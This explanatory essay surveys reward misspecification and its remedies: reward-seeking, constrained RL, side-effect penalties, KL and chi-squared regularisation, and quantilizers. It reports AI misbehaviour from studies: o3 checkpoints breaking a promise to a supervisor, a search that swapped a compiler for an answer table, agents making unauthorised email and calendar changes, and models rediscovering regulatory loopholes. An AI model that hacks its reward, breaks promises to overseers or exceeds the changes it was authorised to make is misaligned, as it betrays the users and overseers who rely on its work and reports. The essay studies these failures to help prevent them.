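The arguments so far assume an agent that tries to get a high score. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up, but doesn't automatically make the robot care about the button.

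Turner argued that training which selects for high reward need not produce systems that seek it, because it also selects for everything that accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a red door, training favours reaching the door, and approaching red things, as strongly as it favours seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people don't single-mindedly pursue that goal.

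Some theorems guarantee that a learning method will find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in the real world, because an agent would have to try everything, including actions that would destroy it. That argument fits the Countdown-Code experiments, in which most models never learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone.

Pope has made a similar point about language models. Training put enormous pressure on GPT-3, an early large model, to predict text with low error, but GPT-3 doesn't behave as if it wants low error. According to Pope, if you asked it to choose its own training text, it wouldn't automatically choose whatever was easiest to predict.

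This objection removes an important step from some arguments for Russell's claim. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training procedure is the optimiser, and the trained network is what it produces. The network may be a collection of habits that worked in training, with no drive to find new ways to raise its score. A robot trained on city pavements might pass people too closely without planning to clear people off the streets. Armstrong's widget maker and the paperclip AI make such plans, so the arguments about them don't automatically apply to a trained network.

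But training still favours behaviour that scores well. Suppose a delivery robot has no goals and can't plan. At first, it takes a route that leaves people a metre of space on 90% of its trips, and a slightly quicker route that leaves 5 centimetres on the other 10%. If each round of training raises the odds of the quicker route by a tenth, the robot will take it on 93% of its trips after 50 rounds. The free variable has moved a long way even though the robot never tried to save time, and the racing boat needn't have been trying to score points either.

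A note added to Turner's essay also limits the argument to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy without planning ahead. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern disagrees and thinks a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do treat reward as the target. A satnav or chess program that searches for the option with the highest score certainly has that score as its target, whether or not it was trained. The same was true of the search procedure that discarded Codex's real compiler in favour of a table of answers.

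Recent evidence also suggests that training can make a model pay more attention to what earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents. In one set of documents, the automated grader that scores the model's work rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences.

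The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the rate by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. The researchers found a similar trend in harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership. The trend was weaker on some tasks, and the researchers don't know why.

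These results don't refute Turner. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Turner has since accepted that a language model already knows about rewards when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about them. The difference between habit and such reasoning matters a lot in practice for free variables. A model with only learned habits will move the variables that were worth moving in training, but one that works out what the grader rewards could also find new ones to move in unfamiliar situations.

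## What do added penalties and limits achieve, and how do they fail?

If designers know which free variable they care about, they can add it to the objective with a weight, or they can set a limit that no solution may break. Take the website with revenue *x* and community well-being *y*, where *x*² + *y*² can be at most 100 and true value is *x* + *y*:

| What the designers add | *x* | *y* | True value |
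|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Weight of 0.1 on *y* | 9.95 | 0.995 | 10.95 |
| Weight of 0.5 on *y* | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| Weight of 1 on *y* | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| Weight of 2 on *y* | 4.47 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| Limit: *y* at least 3 | 9.54 | 3 | 12.54 |
| Limit: *y* at least 6 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

A weight of 0.1 on well-being barely helps, because the system keeps trading well-being for revenue until one more unit of revenue would use up 10 units of well-being. With a weight of 0.5, it stops when one more unit would use up 2. Too large a weight also does harm, because the system then gives up too much revenue.

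The limit of 6 gives a total of 14, but the designers have to know that 6 is a sensible threshold. The system also stays exactly at the limit, because it gains nothing by exceeding it.

A weight of 0.75 would lead to the same point as the limit of 6, but the two methods give different results when the budget changes. If the budget grows from 100 to 400, the weight leads to (16, 12), while the limit leads to (19.08, 6) and all the growth goes to revenue. If the budget shrinks to 25, the weight leads to (4, 3), but no point within the budget satisfies the limit. With the straight-line budget *x* + *y* ≤ 10, the limit gives (4, 6), whereas any weight other than 1 leads to a corner.

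### A weight that training adjusts

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit and the training procedure finds the weight. Suppose the website starts with no weight on well-being, and after each round a program raises the weight by a tenth of the shortfall below 6. Well-being rises from 0 to 5.14, then 5.65, then 5.84, and approaches 6 as the weight approaches 0.75. If well-being exceeded 6, the weight would fall. This weight is a Lagrange multiplier, like λ in the original website example.

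*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this method to language models. One network scores how helpful an answer is (*r*), and another scores how harmful it is (*c*). Training alternates between updating the language model to raise *r* − λ*c* and updating λ.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) explains that most methods limit the average cost of a model's answers because it is hard to make a neural network keep every possible answer below a threshold. A model can therefore meet the limit and still give some bad answers. With a limit of 0, for example, it could give 90 answers with a cost of −1 and 10 with a cost of 9.

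*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) tested what happens when the penalty weight λ is too low or too high. Open models from the Llama and Qwen families wrote several answers to each prompt, and a program picked the one with the highest *r* − λ*c*. When λ was below the calibrated value, average harm exceeded the limit. When λ was above it, the answers met the limit but lost more helpfulness than necessary.

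A small example shows why. Suppose the limit on harm is 1 and there are three candidate answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 7.1 | 5 | −4 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 6.7 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

B is the most helpful answer within the limit, and any λ between 0.5 and 3 selects it. A lower λ selects the harmful answer A, and a higher one selects C, which is safe but much less helpful.

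*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the threshold. On the website, this would mean subtracting *p* points for each unit that well-being is below 6. With *p* at 0.5, well-being would still settle at 4.47. But any *p* above 0.75 gives exactly (8, 6), because the penalty disappears once well-being reaches 6. Designers who are unsure of the right size can therefore choose a large penalty, which they can't safely do with an ordinary weight.

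### Freezing what the objective omits, or changing the objective

All these methods require someone to name and measure the variable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that people can gain from an incomplete objective in two other ways. Both can be tried on the website with four attributes. It started with 2 units of revenue, 4 of engagement quality, 4 of variety and 8 of well-being, a total of 18. Maximising revenue and engagement quality reduced the total to 14.14.

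One remedy is to hold every omitted attribute at its current value. If the proxy also values the remaining attributes as people do, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. On the website, variety stays at 4 and well-being at 8, which leaves 20 units of budget for the other two attributes. The best the system can do is 3.16 of each, for a total of 18.32. This prevents the harm but also rules out most of the possible gain, since the best total is 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and mostly unknown set of attributes.

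The other remedy is to let people revise the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing. A robot could destroy a huge amount of variety for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacted, so the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. The guarantee holds only if the robot is efficient, meaning that it never lowers an omitted attribute without some gain in return. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and it must not interfere with their ability to revise the proxy.

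People then include in the proxy the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of budget. On the website, that is revenue, the scarcest attribute. If the robot raises revenue by the fastest route, revenue reaches 3.78 while the other three attributes shrink by about 5.5%, and the total rises to 18.90. Revenue, engagement quality and variety are then equally scarce. If the proxy can include only one or two attributes, no available proxy is certain to help, so people should stop the robot. If it can include three, they can add all the scarce ones and continue to the best state.

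Early stopping also depends on good timing, but it ends the optimisation permanently, whereas revising the proxy lets the robot keep optimising in a better direction.

Combining the remedies works best. At each stage, the robot may change only the two attributes that are worth the most and the least per unit of budget. On the website, it first trades well-being for revenue until there are 5.83 units of each, which raises the total to 19.66. It then evens out revenue and engagement quality at 5 each, and finally well-being and variety, which brings the website to the best possible state, with 5 of everything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this procedure always approaches the best state in their model. But people have to know which attribute matters most at every stage, and the robot has to leave the others alone.

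### Penalties for variables nobody has listed

Could a robot avoid damaging things without a list of them? Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied penalties on change in general. The agent's total reward at each step is

task reward − β × *d*(current state; baseline state)

where *d* measures how far the world has moved from some baseline and β sets the strength of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a hard limit because some irreversible changes are necessary. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, but the seconds saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for the vase.

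A simple choice for *d* is whether the agent could still return to the baseline. This fails because any irreversible change brings the maximum penalty, so the agent is penalised the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability instead counts how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

*d* = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0)

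Here *R*(*a*; *s*) is 1 if the agent can get from *a* to *s* and 0 if it can't, or a value in between if slower routes count for less. Suppose that in the gridworld where a box blocks the way, 100 states were reachable at first. If pushing the box into a corner leaves 40 of them reachable and pushing it aside leaves 90, the penalties are 0.6 and 0.1. With β at 10, the safe push loses 5 fewer points, which is enough to justify a slightly longer route. In the experiments, agents with this penalty took the safe route, while agents with the simple penalty still pushed the box into the corner.

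Attainable utility preservation measures lost opportunities through a set of extra goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent this reward for taking action *a* in state *s*:

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)

*R* is the task reward, and *Q*ᵢ is how much reward the agent could still collect from extra goal *i* after the action. If one extra goal is to have the box against the left wall, pushing it into the right-hand corner might cut *Q*ᵢ from 10 to 2, and this change of 8 adds to the penalty. The extra goals don't have to include what people want. Turner and colleagues chose them at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect. They argue that actions such as breaking equipment make many goals harder to achieve, so protecting some goals tends to protect others.

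### Which baseline?

A penalty with a badly chosen baseline can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer and the agent only has to reach a goal square. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with either of the new penalties took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. Agents with no penalty mostly left the sushi alone.

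One correction is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere. But the agent may undo effects that people wanted. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, agents rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

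The stepwise baseline avoids both problems in these worlds. It compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing for just the latest step. Saving the vase then adds to the penalty only once, and the agent gains nothing by breaking it later. To catch delayed harm, such as a vase breaking some time after the agent places it on a moving belt, the agent also has to predict what would follow from its action and from doing nothing.

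Doing nothing is still a poor baseline for some tasks. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so a penalty measured against that outcome does not count coffee spilled in the car.

Designers must also choose whether to penalise only the abilities an agent loses or also those it gains. A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, because doing so increases what the agent can do. Turner and colleagues penalised both losses and gains. When their agent could plan ahead, it passed all five of their tests, including one with an off switch. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains can also prevent changes people want.

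### From small grids to a larger world

Agents in these gridworlds face only a few dozen states. *SafeLife*, a video game with billions of states, is a harder test. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, concluded that both kinds of penalty needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds.

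A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents on four of its tasks. The agents earned reward for building or removing certain patterns. The reward ignored green cells, which the designers wanted to preserve. Instead of many random goals, the penalty used a single extra goal, which a network derived by compressing images of the game into one number. The table compares these agents with ordinary ones trained by PPO:

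| Task | Side effects with penalty, as a share of those without | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty did not refer to green cells, but it reduced damage in every task and lowered the reward in only one. Turner and colleagues suspect that it also made the task easier to learn.

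They also tried a cruder penalty on the number of cells that had changed since the start. When only the agent was changing the world, this penalty worked well, and in two tasks it prevented more damage than the new penalty, though with less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent was penalised for changes it hadn't caused. It wandered about and usually earned no reward.

### Side effects of language-model agents

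An office assistant built on a language model can also change things its task doesn't mention. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the request authorised, and a program compared this list with what the assistant did. The assistants made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, with rates from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among successful runs, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, which a test of task success alone would have missed.

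Most of the problems came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails matched the description. The agents were supposed to ask which one, but in 38.8% of these runs they acted before asking. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

Not all of this fits Russell's mechanism. In one task, a user asked for a reply to a customer's complaint, and four of the 11 models also added a comment to an internal ticket about the same problem. The comment didn't help complete the task, so the models probably added it because it looked helpful. A limit on which records a model may change would prevent this, but a more exact objective might not.

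The researchers then told three models to stop and ask before sending anything outside the organisation or changing something the user hadn't named. They tested this on 115 of the riskier tasks:

| Model | Unauthorised changes, before → after | Task success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% → 5.2% | 95.7% → 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% → 12.2% | 93.9% → 80.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% → 7.0% | 97.4% → 84.3% |

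The instruction more than halved unauthorised changes, but it was only a request, so the models could ignore it and sometimes did. Asking them to list their intended changes before acting affected task success less, but clearly reduced unauthorised changes for only one model.

These models are older than the ones in Gray Swan's tests, so newer agents may do better. It can also be unclear where the limit should be. Three people judged 106 possible changes without seeing the official answers. They reached a clear majority on only 78, and the majority matched the official answer on 72 of those.

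### Blocking one route after another

Yudkowsky calls another problem with penalties the "nearest unblocked strategy". As Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains, if designers add a penalty to rule out a system's best plan, the system may choose the most similar plan that doesn't trigger the penalty. For instance, an AI that has to make people happy but is barred from giving them heroin may find another drug with much the same effect.

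In the website example, pressure can move from one variable to the next. Suppose the website has 5 units of each of the four attributes, and its owners now require a revenue of 7. The system could reach this by cutting well-being from 5 to 1. If the designers then require well-being to stay at 5, the system can cut variety to 1 instead, and if they also protect variety, it can cut engagement quality. True value is 18 in each case, so the first two limits don't reduce the loss. Only the third limit, on engagement quality, prevents it, because a revenue of 7 is then impossible.

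The limits help more when the system maximises revenue. With no limits, true value falls to 10. Protecting well-being raises it to 13.66, protecting variety as well raises it to 17.07, and protecting all three keeps it at 20. Adding one limit at a time can therefore work when the list of variables is short.

*Nearest unblocked strategy* accepts that a prohibition can work when designers can check every alternative. In noughts and crosses, they can forbid the centre square and confirm that no other square is equivalent to it. Unforeseen workarounds become a problem when a system searches for whatever achieves its goal, the domain has too many options to check, and the system has no complete description of what people value. The page recommends listing what the system may do, instead of adding to a list of what it may not. A robot limited to ten approved streets can't take an unforeseen eleventh,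 but it also can't take a better street that nobody thought to approve.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when loopholes are repeatedly patched while a language model is being trained. They built 72 simulated sets of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations with later amendments removed. In one, a traveller scores points for reaching a destination cheaply, and can save money by buying a ticket for a longer journey and getting off at the stopover. Reinforcement learning trained the model to write plans that scored well. After each round, the researchers added a rule against every loophole that had worked, and plans that broke a rule earned nothing.

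The trained model rediscovered loopholes corresponding to 61% of the real amendments. The same model without further training, given each new rule in its prompt, did so for 43%. In five of the simulations, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The highest scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes, and later plans often reused earlier tricks, adapted to the wording of the new rules.

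Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20. With stronger penalties, the model took longer to find its first loophole but found about as many in total, probably because a penalty of any size has no effect on a plan that never triggers it.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because plans earned extra reward for beating the previous best score, which encouraged the model to look for new tricks. The results also depend on language models, which simulated the consequences and judged which loopholes matched the real ones. Liu and colleagues treat the results as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a measure of real damage.

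By contrast, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that blocking routes can work well. Protecting the evaluation from tampering, restricting file access and similar changes cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed at about 83%. These changes blocked many routes at once because they removed the agents' access to the scorer instead of forbidding particular tricks. The agents had also finished training, so they couldn't discover new routes through further training. The result doesn't show how long the protection would last if developers trained agents against it.

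### Measures that miss the harm

A penalty can act only on what it measures, which is a proxy for the behaviour it is meant to control. In *Safe RLHF*, the limit applies to a network's estimate of harm, so training can favour harmful answers that the network rates as safe. The language-consistency reward for R1 counts words in the right language, so nonsense in that language would satisfy it.

Relative reachability also fails to penalise some harms, because it is better suited to irreversible damage, such as a broken vase, than to near misses. Suppose the delivery robot passes a pedestrian at 5 centimetres without touching them. The robot can still reach every state it could reach before, so the penalty is zero unless the description of the world includes how frightened people are.

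An imperfect penalty can still be useful. Khalifa and colleagues tried subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward whenever they detected hacking in their arithmetic game, and the number of correct answers recovered and kept rising. Even with the smallest penalty, a detected hack would earn 0.75, while an honest solution would earn 1. But a hack would still earn more than an honest failure, so the model would have a reason to keep hacking problems that were too hard for it to solve. A penalty of 1 would remove that reason, but only if the detector caught every hack.

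The researchers had better results when they removed all the hacks from the worked examples before reinforcement learning began. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout. They had to check the examples only once, whereas a penalty needs a detector that works throughout training.

### Penalties that stop the work

A side-effect penalty can be so strong that the agent does best by doing nothing. In the gridworlds that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli used, reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the game. The agent could then no longer pursue its extra goals, which incurred a penalty of λ. Finishing gained the agent 0.33 points when λ was 0.67, but would have lost it 0.2 when λ was 1.2, so at the higher setting it never finished. In *SafeLife*, agents also became more cautious as the penalty grew and eventually stopped moving.

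Designers can start with a penalty strong enough to keep the agent still and weaken it until the agent does something useful. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest this as a way to reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. It works if the agent becomes useful before it becomes harmful. In the box gridworld, the agent was useful without being harmful over a range of penalty strengths λ, but there is no such range if the only way to do a job damages something.

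Designers also need a way to recognise harm as they weaken the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the penalty weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Nobody has that measure outside a gridworld, so designers would have to notice harm, such as a broken vase, themselves.

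## Does keeping a system close to its starting behaviour help?

Designers can't list every variable people care about, but ordinary behaviour keeps most of those variables in their usual range. Couriers on foot stay at least half a metre from pedestrians without any rule about distance. A robot that has learned to imitate couriers will mostly leave the same gap and handle parcels with similar care. If training for faster delivery changes the robot's behaviour only slightly, these variables should stay close to normal, including the ones nobody thought of.

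Keeping a system close to its starting behaviour involves comparing its choices with those it would have made before training, whereas side-effect penalties compare the state of the world with a baseline. Developers use this remedy mostly for language models, which have usually learned to write readable text from human examples before reinforcement learning begins.

### The KL penalty

The standard method subtracts a penalty from the reward, so that training maximises

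average reward − β × KL(new policy; starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far a policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values. For each outcome, we take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its starting probability, multiply by the new probability, and add up the results. The result is in nats if we use natural logarithms. The KL is zero if nothing has changed, and infinite if the new policy ever does something the starting policy never did.

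The best policy under this objective is the starting policy with every outcome reweighted:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose the delivery robot starts by taking a wide route on 99% of trips and a quicker one, which passes people at 5 centimetres, on the other 1%. The quicker route earns 1 point more. How often the trained robot takes it depends on β:

| β | Trips on the quicker route |
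|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

With β at 0.2, the robot gains 0.59 points of reward on average and moves 2.09 nats from its starting behaviour, for a penalty of 0.42. A strong penalty therefore protects pedestrians even though it has no term for them, while a weak one hardly protects them.

A variable that doesn't affect the reward stays where it was. If the robot's lamp was green on 80% of trips before training, it will be green on 80% afterwards, because the formula multiplies the probability of every colour by the same factor. A weakly coupled variable moves only a little. If the quicker route earned 0.01 points more, training with a β of 0.2 would raise its odds by 5%. Without a penalty, the robot would eventually take the quicker route on every trip for the same 0.01 points.

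When a reward depends only on whether an answer is right, policies that produce very different wording can all get a perfect score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a KL penalty also implicitly selects one of these policies. As β approaches zero, the selected policy approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of its right answers unchanged.

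The formula also preserves the share of wrong answers among those the reward accepts. If a tenth of the answers that a checker accepts for a question are wrong at the start, a tenth of them remain wrong at any β. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested whether ordinary gradient training follows this rule by training a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each problem. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this share to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the share rose to 16% on average, though individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%.

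The network departed from the formula because it used the same weights for every problem. When the checker for one problem rejects a wrong answer, the network becomes less likely to give that answer on other problems, and more likely to if the checker accepts it. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the difference between shared and unshared wrong answers disappeared.

### Selecting for a high score also selects for error

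Moving far from ordinary behaviour is risky because selecting for high scores also selects for errors in the score. Suppose each of 1,000 candidate answers has a true value and an error, both drawn independently from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score is their sum. The highest of the 1,000 scores averages about 4.58, half of which is error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the winner's score divides between true value and error in proportion to their variances. If the error had four times the variance of the true value, the winner would score about 7.25, of which only 1.45 would be true value. This is regressional Goodhart's law, which makes selection less effective but not harmful.

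The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. A bell curve has a light tail, and the chance of a value more than 10 standard deviations above its average is less than 1 in 10²³. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1, so that one error in 100 exceeds 10. The winner is then almost all error:

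| Candidates | True value of the winner, bell-curve error | Typical largest error, heavy tail | True value of the winner, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 38 | About 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 1,200 | Almost 0 |

With the heavy-tailed error, picking the highest-scoring of ten candidates gives more true value than picking the highest-scoring of a thousand, because a thousand candidates nearly always include one with an error too large for any true value to match. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error determines whether too much optimisation is merely useless for the goal or harmful to it.

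### Scores that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They used this model to label which answers were better, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on those labels. Finally, they optimised answers against each proxy and scored them with the large model.

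The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. When the optimisation consisted of picking the best of *n* answers, the curve fitted a simple formula:

true score = *d*(*a* − *b* × *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. For example, if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 when the KL is 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It falls back to zero at 16 nats, or the best of about 24 million. The formula for reinforcement learning has log *d* in place of the last *d*. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

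Larger proxies and more training data gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was hardly better than guessing. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation than smaller ones, but their true scores peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues also tried several strengths of KL penalty in reinforcement learning. The true score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting behaviour, so adding a penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the settings they used. If it holds more widely, a KL penalty can keep a model from moving too far, but it can't give the model a higher true score at a given distance.

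Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Correcting for answer length, a free variable, didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

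Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain a fall in the true score. Either the errors had heavier tails or they were related to the true value.

### A large change with a tiny KL

A KL penalty may not stop a model from exploiting heavy-tailed errors in its reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if rewards under the starting policy have a heavy tail, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. When errors in the reward cause the heavy tail, these policies may have no more true value than the starting one.

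For example, suppose that one strange answer has a starting probability of 10⁻¹² and a proxy reward of a million. A new policy gives that answer with probability 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before. This adds 1,000 to the average reward. The probability has grown by a factor of a billion, but the logarithm of a billion is only 20.7, and KL multiplies that by the new probability, 0.001. The total KL is about 0.02 nats, a hundredth of the KL for the delivery robot's change from 1% to 60%.

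An even rarer answer can add the same average reward with less divergence from the starting behaviour. If an answer has a starting probability of 10⁻¹⁸ and a reward of a billion, raising its probability to one in a million adds 1,000 to the average reward, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats.

The same trick takes far more KL when the reward distribution has a light tail. If the chance of a reward fell exponentially with its size, an answer with a reward of a million would have a starting probability of about e^(−1,000,000). Raising that probability to 0.001 would take about 1,000 nats of KL.

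The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them, because it can reinforce only the answers that a model tries. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL than to end at a policy with almost no KL. The theorem still rules out the argument that a small KL guarantees safety, because a model with a small KL can sometimes do something extreme.

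### Heavier penalties for rare outcomes

The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to this kind of change. To calculate it, we square each outcome's new probability, divide by its starting probability, add up the results and subtract 1. For the answer whose probability went from 10⁻¹² to 0.001, this gives about a million, compared with a KL divergence of 0.02.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends a penalty of λ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. In the example, the square root is 1,000, the same as the gain in reward, so for any λ above 1 the penalty for this change alone is larger than the gain.

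Their argument starts from why designers choose a proxy in the first place. Average speed is a sensible proxy for good traffic because, in ordinary traffic, the two go together. They call the correlation between proxy and true value under the starting policy *r*, and prove that

gain in true value ≥ (1/*r*) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × chi-squared))

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the starting policy. Suppose that *r* is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 2. If the chi-squared divergence is 4, true value has risen by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8, or 1 standard deviation. If the divergence is 16, the bound is −0.5, so true value may have fallen. The guarantee doesn't apply to a policy that does anything the starting policy never did.

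Laidlaw and colleagues also changed the penalty to compare how often the trained and starting policies reach each situation and take each action there. A standard KL penalty compares the actions the two policies would take in the same situation, but small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than usual looked similar to the starting policy at each step, yet it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The change matters for agents that take many steps, but it makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt.

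They tested the penalties in five settings, including the motorway simulation in which cars learned to block a slip road. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better:

| Setting | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
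| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Optimising without a penalty was much worse than not optimising at all, and either penalty prevented most of the damage. Chi-squared was only slightly better than KL for the language model. In the glucose simulation, a KL penalty that compared situations reached −48.9, so most of the improvement came from comparing situations. Each figure is for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which designers of a real system can't measure.

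In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider the guarantee too weak in the worst case. Their method trains a policy against the least favourable true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In their experiments, it did better than the earlier method on that worst case. Neither method has information about situations that the starting policy never reaches, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

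### Choosing at random from the best ordinary actions

Laidlaw and colleagues mention quantilizers, proposed by Taylor in 2016, as another alternative. A quantilizer scores the actions that the starting policy might take, keeps the best fraction *q* and picks one of those at random, with the same relative probabilities as under the starting policy. If *q* is 1% and the delivery robot samples 1,000 ordinary routes, it picks one of the ten fastest at random.

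A quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour. If ordinary behaviour causes some kind of harm once in 10,000 actions, a quantilizer with *q* at 1% causes that harm at most 1% of the time, even if every harmful action is among the top 1%. The designers need to know only that the harm is rare in ordinary behaviour, not what it is.

The answer with a starting probability of 10⁻¹² could therefore rise to at most 10⁻¹⁰, which would add 0.0001 to the average reward instead of 1,000. A quantilizer with *q* at 1% has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from its starting policy. A policy with the same divergence but no cap could give the strange answer about 18% of the time.

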